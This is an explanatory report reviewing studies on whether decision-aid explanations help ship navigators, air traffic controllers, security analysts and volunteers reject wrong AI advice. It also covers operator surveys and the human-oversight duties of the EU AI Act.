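van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes how the researchers designed a display for this job. They observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what people need to know to avoid collisions, then developed the interface in workshops with five navigators. The display follows the system through four stages: detecting objects, assessing the risk, planning a manoeuvre and carrying it out.

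In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret the system's output in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display revealed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness, but transparency cancelled this effect on one part of it, understanding the system's reasoning. But when the display included the reasoning, navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and what it would do next. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore warn developers to take care when using the approach in time-critical work.

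Some of the gain in awareness was almost guaranteed, because people can more easily answer questions about a system's reasoning when they can see it on the screen. The gain is still useful, since a supervisor has to understand a plan before judging it. But someone can understand why a system plans to turn to starboard without noticing that it has failed to detect a fishing boat on that side.

This trial measured navigators' awareness, workload and the time they needed to understand the system, but not how many bad manoeuvres they stopped. Measuring that would require the system to plan some bad manoeuvres, and the published results describe no such test.

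In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues measured navigators' awareness by questioning them about the situation during a simulation. Navigators preferred the layers of information that helped them anticipate what would happen. But the added layers did not improve every part of their awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

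A navigator who understands a correct plan and agrees with it has no reason to interfere. But a clear forecast of a safe passage could also make people less likely to look for a ship that the forecast left out. We cannot tell from the preference for forecasts which of these happened.

### Heatmaps for air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers could already see potential conflicts between aircraft on their screens. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested software that also proposed a solution. It used a genetic algorithm, which starts with many possible sets of routes and repeatedly alters and recombines mostly the best ones. The algorithm scored each set by how long any conflicts lasted, how long the routes were and how many times they changed direction.

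One version of the display showed only the chosen solution: the new routes, the order of the instructions and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The other added a heatmap of the alternatives the algorithm had tried. Green areas showed where an aircraft could turn and stay more than seven nautical miles from the others, while red areas showed where a turn would bring it closer than that. A controller who wanted to know why the software had not turned an aircraft left could look for red on that side.

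The heatmap of the algorithm's search is a more useful explanation than a list of the inputs that influenced the algorithm, because it shows what would happen if the controller did something else. But it reflects only the algorithm's criteria. Experienced controllers said they also try to spread the delays fairly among several flights. The algorithm did not fully take this into account, and the heatmap could not show that.

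The trial took place in a realistic simulator at France's civil aviation school. Eleven participants were experts with an average of 15 years' operational experience, most of them now instructors, and ten were students about to start work at a control centre. Each participant used both displays, completing a warm-up scenario and then one measured scenario for each display.

The researchers estimated mental workload from electrical activity in the brain, dividing the strength of the slow theta rhythm at the front by that of the alpha rhythm further back. The ratio was lower with the heatmap (p = 0.034). Cartocci and colleagues give an effect size of 0.016, which sounds tiny. It is the share of all the variation in the data, and about 90% of that variation came from differences between people that neither the display nor their level of expertise explained. The published sums of squares also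 allow a comparison with the unexplained variation within each person:

$$\frac{0.313}{0.313 + 1.139} \approx 0.22$$

The display accounted for about 22% of the variation on this measure, so its effect was small compared with the differences between controllers but not negligible.

Participants were also slightly more willing to use the heatmap (p = 0.048), but they did not expect it to improve their work any more than the simpler display (p = 0.62). A second brain measure, which Cartocci and colleagues interpret as acceptance, gave p = 0.07. With four outcomes, the usual correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, which none of these differences would meet.

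In interviews, the students generally preferred the heatmap, but the experts ended up favouring the simpler display. The experts worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen, hide critical information and draw their attention to one part of the traffic. The heatmap's effect on willingness to use the software did not differ significantly between the two groups, but a trial of 21 people could easily have missed a real difference.

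Even the lower workload is ambiguous. The heatmap may have made the proposed solution easier to check, or it may have made controllers comfortable enough to check it less. Either would reduce mental effort, but only the first would make flying safer. A record of the controllers' decisions could show which happened, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure speed, accuracy or errors. Their suggestion that such displays could reduce errors and speed up decisions is therefore untested.

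The trial included no planned software errors, but the software's solutions sometimes differed from those the controllers had in mind. According to the interviews, this made some participants, especially the students, doubt their own solutions. They learned something when the software was right, but when their own solution was just as good, they needlessly lost confidence and time, a delay that could matter in real traffic.

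Spaceflight researchers have begun to compare types of explanation. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task*, Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) use a simulator to study how the type of explanation affects performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. The study clearly improves on the air traffic trial by recording both performance and preference, because the explanation people like best may not be the one that helps them most. How well the results apply to control rooms depends on whether the participants' training is comparable to that of control room operators and whether the automation makes mistakes.

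In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) use a task closer to diagnosing a plant fault. Participants identify problems on a simulated spacecraft with help from an AI agent, Daphne, whose diagnosis can be uncertain. Each person completes two sessions with different levels of explanation. The more basic level describes the likelihood of each diagnosis in words.

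### Seconds at sea and in a control room

The extra reading time in the ship trial would be harmless in many encounters at sea. Navigators commonly judge a collision risk by the time until two ships are closest to each other. If both hold their course and speed, it is

$$t = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the other ship's position relative to one's own and $\mathbf{v}$ is its relative velocity. For two ships six nautical miles apart, heading straight for each other at 15 knots each, the time is 6/30 of an hour, or 12 minutes. If the reasoning takes ten seconds longer to read, that uses less than 2% of the available time, which is well worth it if it prevents a misunderstanding.

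In an alarm flood, the same ten seconds would take up nearly all of the 11 seconds an operator has for each alarm. The navigators' result therefore gives no reason to expect the same benefit in a flood, where new decisions keep arriving before the operator has finished the last one. Complex traffic also gives people a lot to take in, but it does so by making a single decision harder.

People under time pressure may not look at explanations. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, all the experts who worked with a software agent said in interviews that its explanations were useful, but they rarely asked for one during the task, mainly because they had no time. When they did ask, it was usually because the agent disagreed with their first decision. Cartocci and colleagues cite similar research in which air traffic controllers valued explanations for resolving such disagreements or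 documenting a decision, but often did not need them when the software did what they expected.

This seems to favour explanations that appear only on request, which would keep the screen clear the rest of the time. Controllers in the heatmap trial also wanted such explanations for complex situations. However, a person has to form an opinion before disagreeing with the software. An operator in an alarm flood may have had no time to diagnose the fault, and so would see no reason to question a plausible but wrong answer. They would then leave the explanation closed when they needed it most.

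Explanations could be more useful before an emergency than during one. Controllers thought the heatmap would be more valuable in training and planning than in live traffic, because trainees could use it to learn how the algorithm chooses a solution. They also worried that beginners might copy the algorithm's strategies before developing their own. In the moral-decision study, when the agent worked too fast for the experts to follow, they felt they learned more from watching it than from reading its explanations. Operators might similarly learn a decision aid's weaknesses by watching it in a simulator.

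Another proposal is to let the display adapt to the operator. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that supervisors' unsafe actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. They suggest software that estimates the operator's state in real time and adjusts what it explains and when. In principle, an operator would get the full reasoning when relaxed but only one line when overloaded.

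Such a display would need to recognise overload correctly, and the brain data from the heatmap trial show how hard that is. If a workload measure varies mostly between people, one threshold cannot suit everyone, so the software would have to learn each operator's normal level. It would also have to select which line to keep, and might drop the evidence against its own diagnosis.

An operator who reads the explanation and rejects the advice still has to act. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, examined 12 articles and concluded that transparency is only one step towards oversight, which also requires the authority and ability to intervene. They cite research on automated cars in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. At the rate the Milford Haven operators faced before the explosion, about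 a dozen new alarms would arrive in that time.

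## Experiments on whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

If explanations help people judge advice, people who see them should follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often. Researchers have tested this on thousands of volunteers and a few professionals, with tasks such as solving puzzles and estimating car prices. Explanations often made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. In a few experiments, they helped people catch mistakes, mainly when people could check the reasons themselves. None of these experiments tested trained plant operators in an alarm flood.

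### Why average accuracy can mislead

In the basic experiment, some people receive only advice and others receive the same advice with an explanation. The researchers include some wrong advice, then count how often each group accepts wrong advice (over-reliance) and refuses right advice (under-reliance). If there are only two possible answers, anyone who refuses wrong advice gives the right answer, so average accuracy is

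$$A = r\,a + (1-r)\,c$$

Here $r$ is the share of advice that is right, $a$ is the share of right advice people accept, and $c$ is the share of wrong advice they reject.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people online to judge the prices of used cars with the help of an AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI combined separate assessments of each car's photos and specifications. Half the participants saw only the combined advice, while the rest also saw the two assessments. The table shows the results for cars on which the two assessments agreed.

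| | Combined advice only | Both assessments visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Wrong advice refused | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Average accuracy | 62.5% | 66.3% |

Accuracy rose by almost four percentage points, but participants also accepted 75% of the wrong advice instead of 62.5%. Accuracy rose only because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right. The same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 52.5% if the AI had been right half the time, and it helps only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

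Even with an AI that is right 75% of the time, the extra information could do more harm than good. In 100 cases, it would lead people to accept about seven more correct recommendations and three more wrong ones. The harm would outweigh the benefit if accepting wrong advice is more than 2.2 times as harmful as refusing right advice. This may well be true in a plant, because an operator who refuses a right diagnosis can still find the fault by the usual procedure, while one who accepts a wrong diagnosis may start working on the wrong equipment.

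Researchers can test whether people have become better at telling right advice from wrong by comparing how often they accept each. When participants saw only the combined advice, they accepted right advice 8.3 percentage points more often than wrong advice. When they saw both assessments, the gap was 5 points. The smaller gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign of better judgement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes how often people follow advice from how well they can tell when to follow it.

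### Two accounts of what explanations do

Mishra and colleagues report that Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. This supports the view that people treat an explanation as a reason to agree. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) use the term "white box paradox" to describe how a persuasive explanation can lead people to trust wrong advice.

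One explanation of how people use AI advice is that they check it against the explanations provided, but only if checking is worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports five studies of this idea, in which 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money was at stake. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier research, the explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the maze.

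Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. A route drawn through a maze is a useful explanation because anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. But Fok and Weld think that for most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

If explanations mainly persuade, people who see them should accept more wrong advice, but if people use them to check the advice, they should accept less. The effect could differ between tasks, or for the same operator between a quiet shift and an alarm flood.

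### Visual puzzles and verbal arguments

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, got contrasting results from two tasks. In the first, 100 students in five groups of 20 each attempted ten visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel in a pattern from eight options. The researchers selected the puzzles so that the AI was wrong on four of the ten. Students without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or a probability for each option made no significant difference to accuracy.

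Students with written explanations caught 13 of 80 AI mistakes (16.2%), while those with probabilities caught 30 of 80 (37.5%). The differences among the four groups with AI were not quite significant (p = 0.055). More seriously, the advice with written explanations came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the advice with probabilities came from a specialised puzzle-solving network. The researchers also selected the puzzles separately for each group. One set of mistakes may have been easier to spot, so the experiment does not show that probabilities work better than explanations.

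The measure also understates how often students rejected wrong advice, because a student "caught" a mistake only by rejecting the AI's answer and then finding the right one among the other seven. An operator who rejects a wrong diagnosis without knowing the right one has still avoided a commission error and can keep looking.

In a smaller study with the same kind of puzzle, 27 students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the advice and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of five. When the AI was wrong, the explanation left accuracy unchanged at 33.7%.

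The second task used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty students answered ten questions each, and the AI, ChatGPT-5, was again wrong on four.

| Support | Right advice accepted | Mistakes caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Advice and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
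| Advice and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations accepted more of its correct advice and caught more of its mistakes, which persuasion alone cannot explain. This comparison is also cleaner because the same model gave the advice in every group. Students with explanations still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for accuracy and for mistakes caught, so one set may be a copying error.

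Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. An LSAT question also contains everything needed to check an argument about it. A third possible reason is that the prompts differed. The researchers asked Claude to explain the best choice for the puzzles, but asked ChatGPT-5 to comment briefly on every possible answer to the LSAT questions, so students could compare the alternatives. If comparing answers helped, a decision aid should give the evidence for and against two or three possible faults instead of only justifying its top choice.

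The probabilities were less useful for the LSAT questions because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers. The puzzle-solving network often spread its probabilities over several options, which gave students more reason for doubt.

### More agreement without better judgement

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a pattern closer to persuasion. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

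The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy (p = 0.44). But people followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and the increase seems to have come largely from cases where the AI was wrong. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive had less effect, perhaps because the exaggeration put people off. Plain explanations may therefore be more persuasive than exaggerated ones, so removing emotive language from a control-room display would not solve the problem of operators following wrong advice.

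The breakdown into right and wrong advice was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a similar finding from people who screened real entries to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve. AI recommendations alone improved their decisions. When the recommendations came with written explanations, they followed them more and challenged wrong ones less, but did not make better decisions.

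In the used-car experiment, half the participants in each group also saw written explanations. These raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues point out that the explanations described how the AI had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car. Participants could understand the AI better without learning anything that would reveal a mistake.

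People also treated agreement between the AI's two assessments as confirmation, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. Both assessments came from the same model, so they could share its errors. When the assessments disagreed, showing them barely changed how often people rejected wrong advice (46.2% without them and 46.7% with them).

A control-room display could create the same false reassurance. Suppose one program compares an alarm flood with earlier ones, another traces the alarms through a causal model, and both identify the same pump as the cause. If both depend on the same faulty flow meter, their agreement is weak evidence that the pump is at fault. The display should therefore show which instruments each diagnosis depends on, especially when the diagnoses agree.

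Showing the AI's second choice may be safer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when its first choice was right, and by a non-significant 5.3 points when its first choice was wrong. The paper calls this over-reliance, but people did no worse on the AI's mistakes than they had without help. Showing operators a second diagnosis might not help them when the first is wrong, but this experiment gives no evidence that it would harm them.

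### When people can check the reasons

A reason is easy to check if the reader can compare it with something other than the AI's own output. A student's study time is a sensible reason to predict a pass, but it can't confirm the prediction. "Pump A has stopped" is easier to check, because an operator can look at the pump's motor current. Some participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) took logical fallacies in an explanation as a sign that the AI's decision was unreliable. But looking for fallacies helps only when the mistake shows in the reasoning, not when it comes from a false sensor reading.

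Some evidence from real work suggests that people value advice they can check. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where analysts investigate possible cyberattacks. When the AI assistant made its results easy to verify, the analysts used them in most of their reports. But the study measured the rate of use, which would also be high if the analysts found the results convincing and rarely checked them.

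An explanation is least likely to reveal a factor that the model leaves out. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), Wysocki, Davies and colleagues asked 23 healthcare professionals whether to admit ten fictional patients with cancer and Covid-19. The model assessed only the severity of Covid-19, so it wrongly recommended sending home two patients who needed hospital care for other reasons, such as complications of chemotherapy. The explanation showed the factors behind each recommendation, but it could not list a complication that was not part of the model.

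Wysocki and colleagues found that standard explanations did little to help clinicians understand the model's limitations. They reported less automation bias with explanations, but more confirmation bias among a substantial group of participants. This evidence is weak because clinicians saw only one wrong recommendation without an explanation and one with an explanation, always in that order and for different patients. Any difference could therefore come from the patients or from practice.

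### The explanations people never think of

*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas, 2026) offers a different account of how explanations mislead. When an AI suggests a cause and gives reasons for it, people may never think of other causes. They then look for evidence that fits the suggestion instead of evidence that would distinguish it from the alternatives. Two operators could trust an aid equally but rely on it differently because only one had another fault in mind.

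This might explain why some of the Berlin students opened every necessary reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. If they were looking for signs of the suggested fault, they may have interpreted the readings to fit it. Pham and colleagues do not test their theory, but they make a prediction that others could test. A supportive explanation should narrow people's thinking most if they see it before making their own judgement, while an explanation that compares several causes should broaden it.

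The 27 students who answered puzzles in stages provide some evidence that people's prior judgement affects whether they accept advice. When the AI disagreed with them, the least confident students switched to its answer 81.8% of the time, and the most confident 35.9%. But *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject advice they should have accepted. An operator's first diagnosis is therefore useful mainly as something to compare with the advice.

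People who know the subject should be able to make that comparison more reliably. In the used-car experiment, participants who knew more about cars were more likely to reject wrong advice. The same was true of more experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

### Security analysts and their alerts

Security analysts have a problem much like an alarm flood, because they must sort large numbers of alerts, many of them false. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested four kinds of support on 12 analysts and 12 graduate students, who each classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Everyone used a confidence display, a short written rationale, a counterfactual explanation with adjustable sliders, and a hybrid that showed the confidence level first and the rationale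 on request.

| Support | Accuracy | Average time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

People were significantly more accurate with the hybrid than with confidence or a rationale alone. They were about as accurate with the counterfactual as with the hybrid, but the counterfactual took more effort. People read the written rationales quickly, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. This fits the idea that people judge advice better when they test it than when they only read a justification.

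However, Rajhans does not say how often the AI was wrong or separate the results for right and wrong advice. The higher accuracy could come from people catching more of the AI's mistakes or from following its correct advice more often. No group received advice without explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the explanations improved on advice alone. The higher scores for what Rajhans calls trust calibration come from a questionnaire, so they do not show whether people rejected wrong advice more often.

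The times are more useful. The slowest kind of support took only 4.5 seconds longer per alert than the fastest. That delay may be acceptable for an important alarm, but it would take about 40% of the 11 seconds an operator has for each alarm at the start of an alarm flood.

### What the meta-analyses add

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. Its comparison of AI advice with and without explanations covered 7,706 participants and found that explanations improved accuracy by an average of 0.09 standard deviations. Individual accuracy in the used-car experiment had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of that size would have raised accuracy there by about one point.

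Even that estimate may be too high, because the effect was 0.05 standard deviations and not significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with the highest. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly from one another. Haag measured only accuracy, so even a reliable gain would not show that explanations helped people reject wrong advice.

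An average near zero can also result from large effects in opposite directions. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies to look for one possible cause of such differences. They compared the performance of people using AI with that of people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. When people received explanations but never learned the right answers, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. When they received explanations and learned the right answer after each case, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the plausible range was −0.18 to 0.48.

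Feedback might let people learn which of the AI's reasons tend to accompany wrong advice. But none of the 74 studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Marusich and colleagues gave participants feedback after every decision, and explanations still did not make them more accurate. Perhaps 20 decisions were too few to learn from, or the explanations contained nothing that helped distinguish wrong advice from right. Operators would have to get practice with feedback in a simulator.

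### Cognitive forcing in a control room

Cognitive forcing functions make people think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty decisions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI significantly more than simple explanations did. However, people tended to trust and like the more effective designs less. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait called "need for cognition".

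Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Forcing can also overcorrect. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly.

In a control room, forcing also wastes time whenever the advice is right. Suppose operators must enter their own diagnosis before seeing the aid's, which takes 30 seconds, and that following a wrong diagnosis wastes an hour. The step recovers the time it takes if it prevents one such mistake in every 120 cases. If the aid is wrong 5% of the time and forcing reduces acceptance of its mistakes from 60% to 40%, it prevents one mistake in 100 cases. That saves an average of 36 seconds per case, for a net gain of six seconds.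 If operators also rejected right advice in three more cases out of 100 and lost four minutes each time, they would lose about seven more seconds per case on average, and the step would no longer be worthwhile.

The numbers are illustrative, but small changes in them could tip the balance. The calculation also assumes that the operator can spare 30 seconds for each diagnosis. In an alarm flood, 20 diagnoses would take ten minutes before the operator had acted on any of them, so forcing every decision would defeat the purpose of the aid.

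A better design would force a pause only before decisions that are hard to undo. Such a pause might have helped the pilots who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message. Opening a trend graph on the aid's advice needs no pause, because the operator can close it again. In a nuclear plant, the aid could show its recommended procedure only after operators have picked the one they would start. This would take less time than writing a diagnosis, and if the two procedures differ, the display could highlight the readings that distinguish them.

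Whether a forced step is practical also depends on how much time the operator has. The aid in the formaldehyde-plant experiment could sometimes identify a fault before the first alarm, when an operator would still have time to form an opinion. When a trip is a minute away, even a short forced step may take too long, although a wrong diagnosis could do the most harm then. An automatic protection system is a better safeguard in that situation than a forced step.

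### From volunteers to operators

Most of these experiments differ from a control room in ways that could make operators better or worse than the volunteers at catching mistakes. Operators know their plant, have colleagues and written procedures, and can often check advice against independent instruments, while a volunteer judging a stranger's income has none of these. But volunteers usually face one case at a time, without alarms sounding.

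The AI in these experiments was also wrong more often than a plant would be likely to accept. It was wrong 25% of the time in the used-car experiment and 40% of the time in the main experiments by Cohen and colleagues, whereas an operator might see hundreds of correct diagnoses before the first wrong one. People who keep seeing doubtful advice have reason to stay alert, so the volunteers may have been better at catching mistakes than an operator would be after months with a reliable aid.

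The percentages from these experiments do not carry over to operators, but some of the mechanisms probably do. Treating agreement as confirmation does not depend on being unfamiliar with industrial plants, and neither experts nor volunteers can check a reason against evidence that the display does not provide. The effect of expertise is harder to predict, because knowledge helps people notice mistakes but may also help them justify a wrong diagnosis.

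*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) proposes testing junior and senior security analysts under time pressure, with and without AI, and varying the reasoning and confidence levels they see. A similar experiment with plant operators would be valuable but expensive. A realistic version would give each operator one wrong diagnosis after a long series of right ones. If explanations reduced the share of operators who accepted the wrong diagnosis from 60% to 40%, researchers would need about 95 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

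An experiment would need fewer operators if each received several wrong diagnoses, but only the first would surprise them. After that they would be wary, as in the Berlin experiment on missed faults, and the results would show how operators treat an aid they already distrust.

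## What operators say and what the rules require

Asking operators about decision aids is much easier than testing whether they catch wrong advice. Most surveyed power-grid operators and ships' officers are open to more automation, but many doubt its reliability, and some fear that their colleagues will stop thinking for themselves. European law will require companies to let people override high-risk AI, although the main duties have been delayed from August 2026 to December 2027. Critics argue that an overloaded operator with the right to override is mostly there to take the blame.

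### Grid operators want tools that work

Operators of a high-voltage grid have to keep electricity supply equal to demand. Wind and solar power have made supply harder to predict, and Nordic grids have been moving from 60-minute to 15-minute trading periods, so operators must make adjustments more often. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports a survey of 15 Nordic grid operators. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025) describes what is evidently the same survey in more detail. The questionnaire went out through a contact person at each grid company, and some contacts never replied. The companies also keep their operator numbers confidential, so nobody can calculate a response rate.

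| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with my current support tools | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Support tools improve my job performance | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| I am optimistic about more automated tools | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| More automated tools will make my tasks more efficient | 12 | 3 | 0 |

At least three operators must have been both dissatisfied with their current tools and optimistic about more automated ones. A sample of 15 is too small to show much about grid operators in general. Even if it had been random, the true share of optimists could be anywhere from about 36% to 80%.

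In the written comments, one engineer thought everything would have to be automated because nobody could repeat the present manual work every 15 minutes. Others complained that companies introduced tools before testing them fully, and that users had little say in the design. They asked for more reliable tools, a clearer view of the grid and clearer instructions. One wanted better alarm priorities, because many events currently have the same priority. Nobody asked for an AI to give its reasons in the published comments, though the questionnaire was about tools and automation in general.

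One analyst wanted to calculate numbers once and "trust the processes" instead of double-checking. This would save time if the checks rarely find anything, but it would also remove the step where an operator might catch a wrong result. Another analyst wondered whether operators would still remember the manual procedures after those procedures were automated.

Svensson also interviewed 18 experts on grids, hydropower and nuclear power, nine of whom had worked as operators. Many feared that automation would turn operators into passive observers who lose their skills and then have to step in when something goes wrong. These interviews are not clearly independent support for Bainbridge's argument, because eight of the 18 were specialists or researchers in human factors who probably knew it already, and Svensson used Bainbridge's paper to analyse the interviews.

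### Navigators and an assistant that was always right

Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 people for *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, recruiting them through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network. About half were captains or officers of the watch. Another 100 opened the survey but did not complete it.

Participants looked at electronic charts and ship-tracking images of a possible collision and described what they would do. They then saw the images again with an AI assistant's decision and scores for how much the ship's speed and rudder had influenced it. A second, more ambiguous situation added four ships, a fishing boat and a buoy. The researchers had prepared the assistant's decisions themselves and made them all correct.

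On average, participants rejected statements that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about statements that it deserved their trust. Their trust was about the same in both situations (p = 0.94). They found the output easy to understand and mostly said it had not changed what they intended to do. Their own decisions were generally right, so the assistant's advice usually matched what they already planned, and their answers do not show that they would resist bad advice.

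Jirak and colleagues found that participants who rated the assistant more favourably tended to agree less that they would override it if their own view differed. They do not say how strong this relationship was, and the questionnaire items did not fit together well as a single scale. But if a clear explanation makes people like an assistant more, it might also make them less willing to override it.

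In their comments, participants expected the assistant to save time and give young officers confidence. They worried about faulty sensors, false or jammed GPS signals, and traffic in which one encounter leads to another. They also feared that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic for themselves. One said that an officer "would stop thinking by himself". The explanation they had seen did not address these concerns. Its scores for speed and rudder cannot show that a GPS position is false, or that a safe turn now will cause a conflict with another ship five minutes later. Showing which sensors agree and what traffic to expect after the manoeuvre would better address the concerns about sensors and traffic.

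### Why a trust score does not measure reliance

Neither survey recorded what people did when the advice was wrong. Suppose two navigators both rate their trust in an assistant as three out of five, and both accept 90% of its correct advice. The first also accepts 90% of its wrong advice, while the second accepts only 30%. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the first navigator agrees with it in 90% of all cases and the second in 87%. Despite their identical trust scores and similar agreement rates, the first is three times as likely to follow wrong advice.

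People also cannot report an error they did not notice. The Berlin students who opened the right readings without taking them in might honestly have described themselves in a survey as careful checkers. Surveys are better evidence of which tools operators will refuse to use, which alarms annoy them and which failures they have seen.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its most demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, so a decision aid in a grid control room could qualify. Oil refineries are not listed, although product-safety rules may cover AI built into some of their equipment. Aircraft and marine equipment have their own safety laws, which are meant to take the Act's requirements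 into account.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a grid company, rather than the person on shift. The supplier must provide instructions that state how accurate the system is and which known circumstances could reduce that accuracy. The Act does not prescribe any type of explanation, such as feature attribution, so a company could meet much of this duty through documents and training. That may suit control rooms, because an operator in an alarm flood has no time to study a system's limits.

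Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since many of the Berlin students followed a wrong diagnosis despite an explicit warning. Stopping a decision aid does not stop the plant, and it leaves the operator with all the original alarms.

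Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This list covers nearly everything an operator's authority depends on, but it does not mention time. None of the three articles sets a minimum time for a decision or requires a test in which operators receive wrong advice.

These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It postponed the three articles without changing them. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same new date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August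 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For machinery, the EU will instead write the relevant requirements into its machinery law, also from August 2028, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

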